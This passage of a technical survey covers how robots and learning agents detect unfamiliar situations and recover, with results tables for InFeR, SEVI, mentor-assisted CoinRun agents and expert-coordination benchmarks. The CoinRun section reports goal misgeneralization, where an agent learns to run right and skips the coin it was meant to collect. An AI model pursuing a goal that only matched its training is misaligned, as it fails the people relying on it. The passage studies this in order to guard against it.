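| Same, trained on actions recorded one step late | 0% | 50% |
| Same, after a push at the start | 10% | 70% |
| Push the cylinder to a target | 20% | 25% |

The benefit was largest where the policy strayed furthest from the demonstrations. But the first test had only 20 trials, and the gain on the pushing task is too small to mean much. The density also contains no information about obstacles, so an arm pushed behind a box might try to return through it.

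A mobile robot can instead work out which part of the camera image is unfamiliar and turn away from it. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, retrain a navigation policy so that its encoder describes each familiar image by bell curves close to the standard one, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD score measures how far the curves for a new image differ from this standard:

½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

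Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each latent number. A number with σ = 1 adds 0 to the score if μ = 0 and 4.5 if μ = 3.

To find what caused a high score, the method calculates how strongly each part of the encoder's last feature map affects the score. This gives a heatmap of the image, which the method divides into left, middle and right strips. If the unfamiliar part is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise, it backs up by reversing its recent actions. If several attempts fail, it asks a person for help.

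Wang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot, with ten trials per problem. The comparison robot detected unfamiliar images the same way but chose its recovery actions at random. For a blacked-out camera or a dead end, the right response was to ask for help.

| Problem | Handled with heatmap | Handled at random | Time with heatmap | Time at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out camera | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
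| Dead end | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8.5 s | 17.4 s |
| Clutter with a way out | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6.7 s | 10.4 s |
| Person or object suddenly close | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |

The heatmap mainly saved time around fixed obstacles. The difference between 8 and 5 successes, in ten trials each, could easily be chance. The robot also completed a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park without help. Backing up carries a risk too, because the cameras cover only 140 degrees and someone may have stepped behind the robot.

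Another option is to learn recovery from examples. *SEVI* (2026) trains a separate recovery policy on recordings of people steering a robot away from near-failures, with 150 recordings for each simulated task and 200 for plugging in a real USB connector. Recovery involves a narrower range of situations than the whole task, so it takes fewer demonstrations to learn. High uncertainty can trigger this policy. However, the policy is rewarded during training only for reducing predicted risk, so it may lead the robot to a state that seems safe but is still unfamiliar.

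### Asking someone who knows better

An agent can make a mistake without appearing to be in trouble. In the video game CoinRun, an agent is trained to collect a coin that is always at the far right of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent often jumps over it and keeps running right. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

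Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could ask for help in time. Whenever it asked, a mentor agent trained on levels with the coin in random places chose its next action. The researchers compared several rules for when to ask, on 1,000 levels and at equal rates of asking.

Under five of the rules, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than never asking, but most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had missed the coin. Another rule used Deep SVDD, a network that maps familiar inputs close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the OOD score. It worked better on the agent's latent state than on the raw image, where the coin covers only a few pixels, but it did no better than asking at random moments. Random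 requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent reaches the coin.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further rules directly on the test levels, which a real system couldn't do. The rule that received the image triggered requests for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and in none without it. The rule that received the agent's latent state triggered them in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The latent state apparently contained no usable information about the coin. The agent could succeed during training by running right, so training didn't require its encoder to represent the coin. A detector that uses the latent state can't flag a difference that the encoder has removed.

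*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agent can hand control to the expert and take it back at any step. Each step of help reduces the agent's reward by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and α is 0.5, each step of help subtracts 0.1 points.

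The agent can't practise with the expert before deployment, so the researchers use stand-ins to set the threshold. They train a weaker copy of the agent on fewer tasks and let it ask the original agent for help in the training environment. They then use the threshold that works best for this pair with the real agent and expert. To make the copy about as weak as the agent will be after deployment, they need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do there.

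No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more complex methods in several. Simple measures of the agent's confidence in its actions clearly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the CoinRun study. Developers therefore have to test the methods on their own task and include random asking in the comparison. A method trained with access to the real expert and test tasks did much better in ten environments, so the other methods could still improve a lot.

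### When the backup is also out of its depth

The decision rule so far assumes that deferring always prevents the failure. If the backup fails with probability *q*, deferring costs *D* + *qF* on average, and the planner should defer only when

(*p* − *q*)*F* > *D*

Suppose *p* is 8% after an alarm and *D*/*F* is 0.5%. Deferring is worthwhile if *q* is 1%, but makes matters worse if *q* is 10%. *q* has to apply to the situation that caused the alarm, because the same problem may affect the backup. For example, a remote operator who sees through the robot's camera can't help much when the camera is covered in mud.

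A learned backup policy is also limited by its training data. The recovery policies in *SafeExplorer* (2026) took 3 to 10 million simulated steps to train, with each run starting from random poses meant to resemble the task policy's failures. The policy for a four-legged "ant" robot remained unreliable. Its measured success rate may also be too optimistic, because the designers chose the starting poses for the test and never included the robot lying face down, which is how the task policy can leave it. A fairer test would start the backup from states in which the detector raised an alarm.

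Human helpers have limits that these experiments leave out. The experts in the study by Danesh and colleagues are programs that suit the test tasks and respond instantly, and the penalty for asking them is always the same. A person may need several seconds to understand the situation, and frequent requests are tiring. In the base-rate example, the operator would receive 495 false alarms along with 95 real ones. It would also be impractical for a person to take over for a single step, as in CoinRun.

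If the robot has several backups, it should choose the one with the lowest *D* + *qF*. A second detector, trained on the backup's data, can help estimate *q*. UNISafe has a simple version of this check, which stops the robot when even the safety policy's action is too uncertain. But stopping helps only if the robot can stay where it is, which a drone in mid-air can't do. The drone must already have a landing site within reach when the alarm goes off, and a controller that can get it there without the failed sensor.
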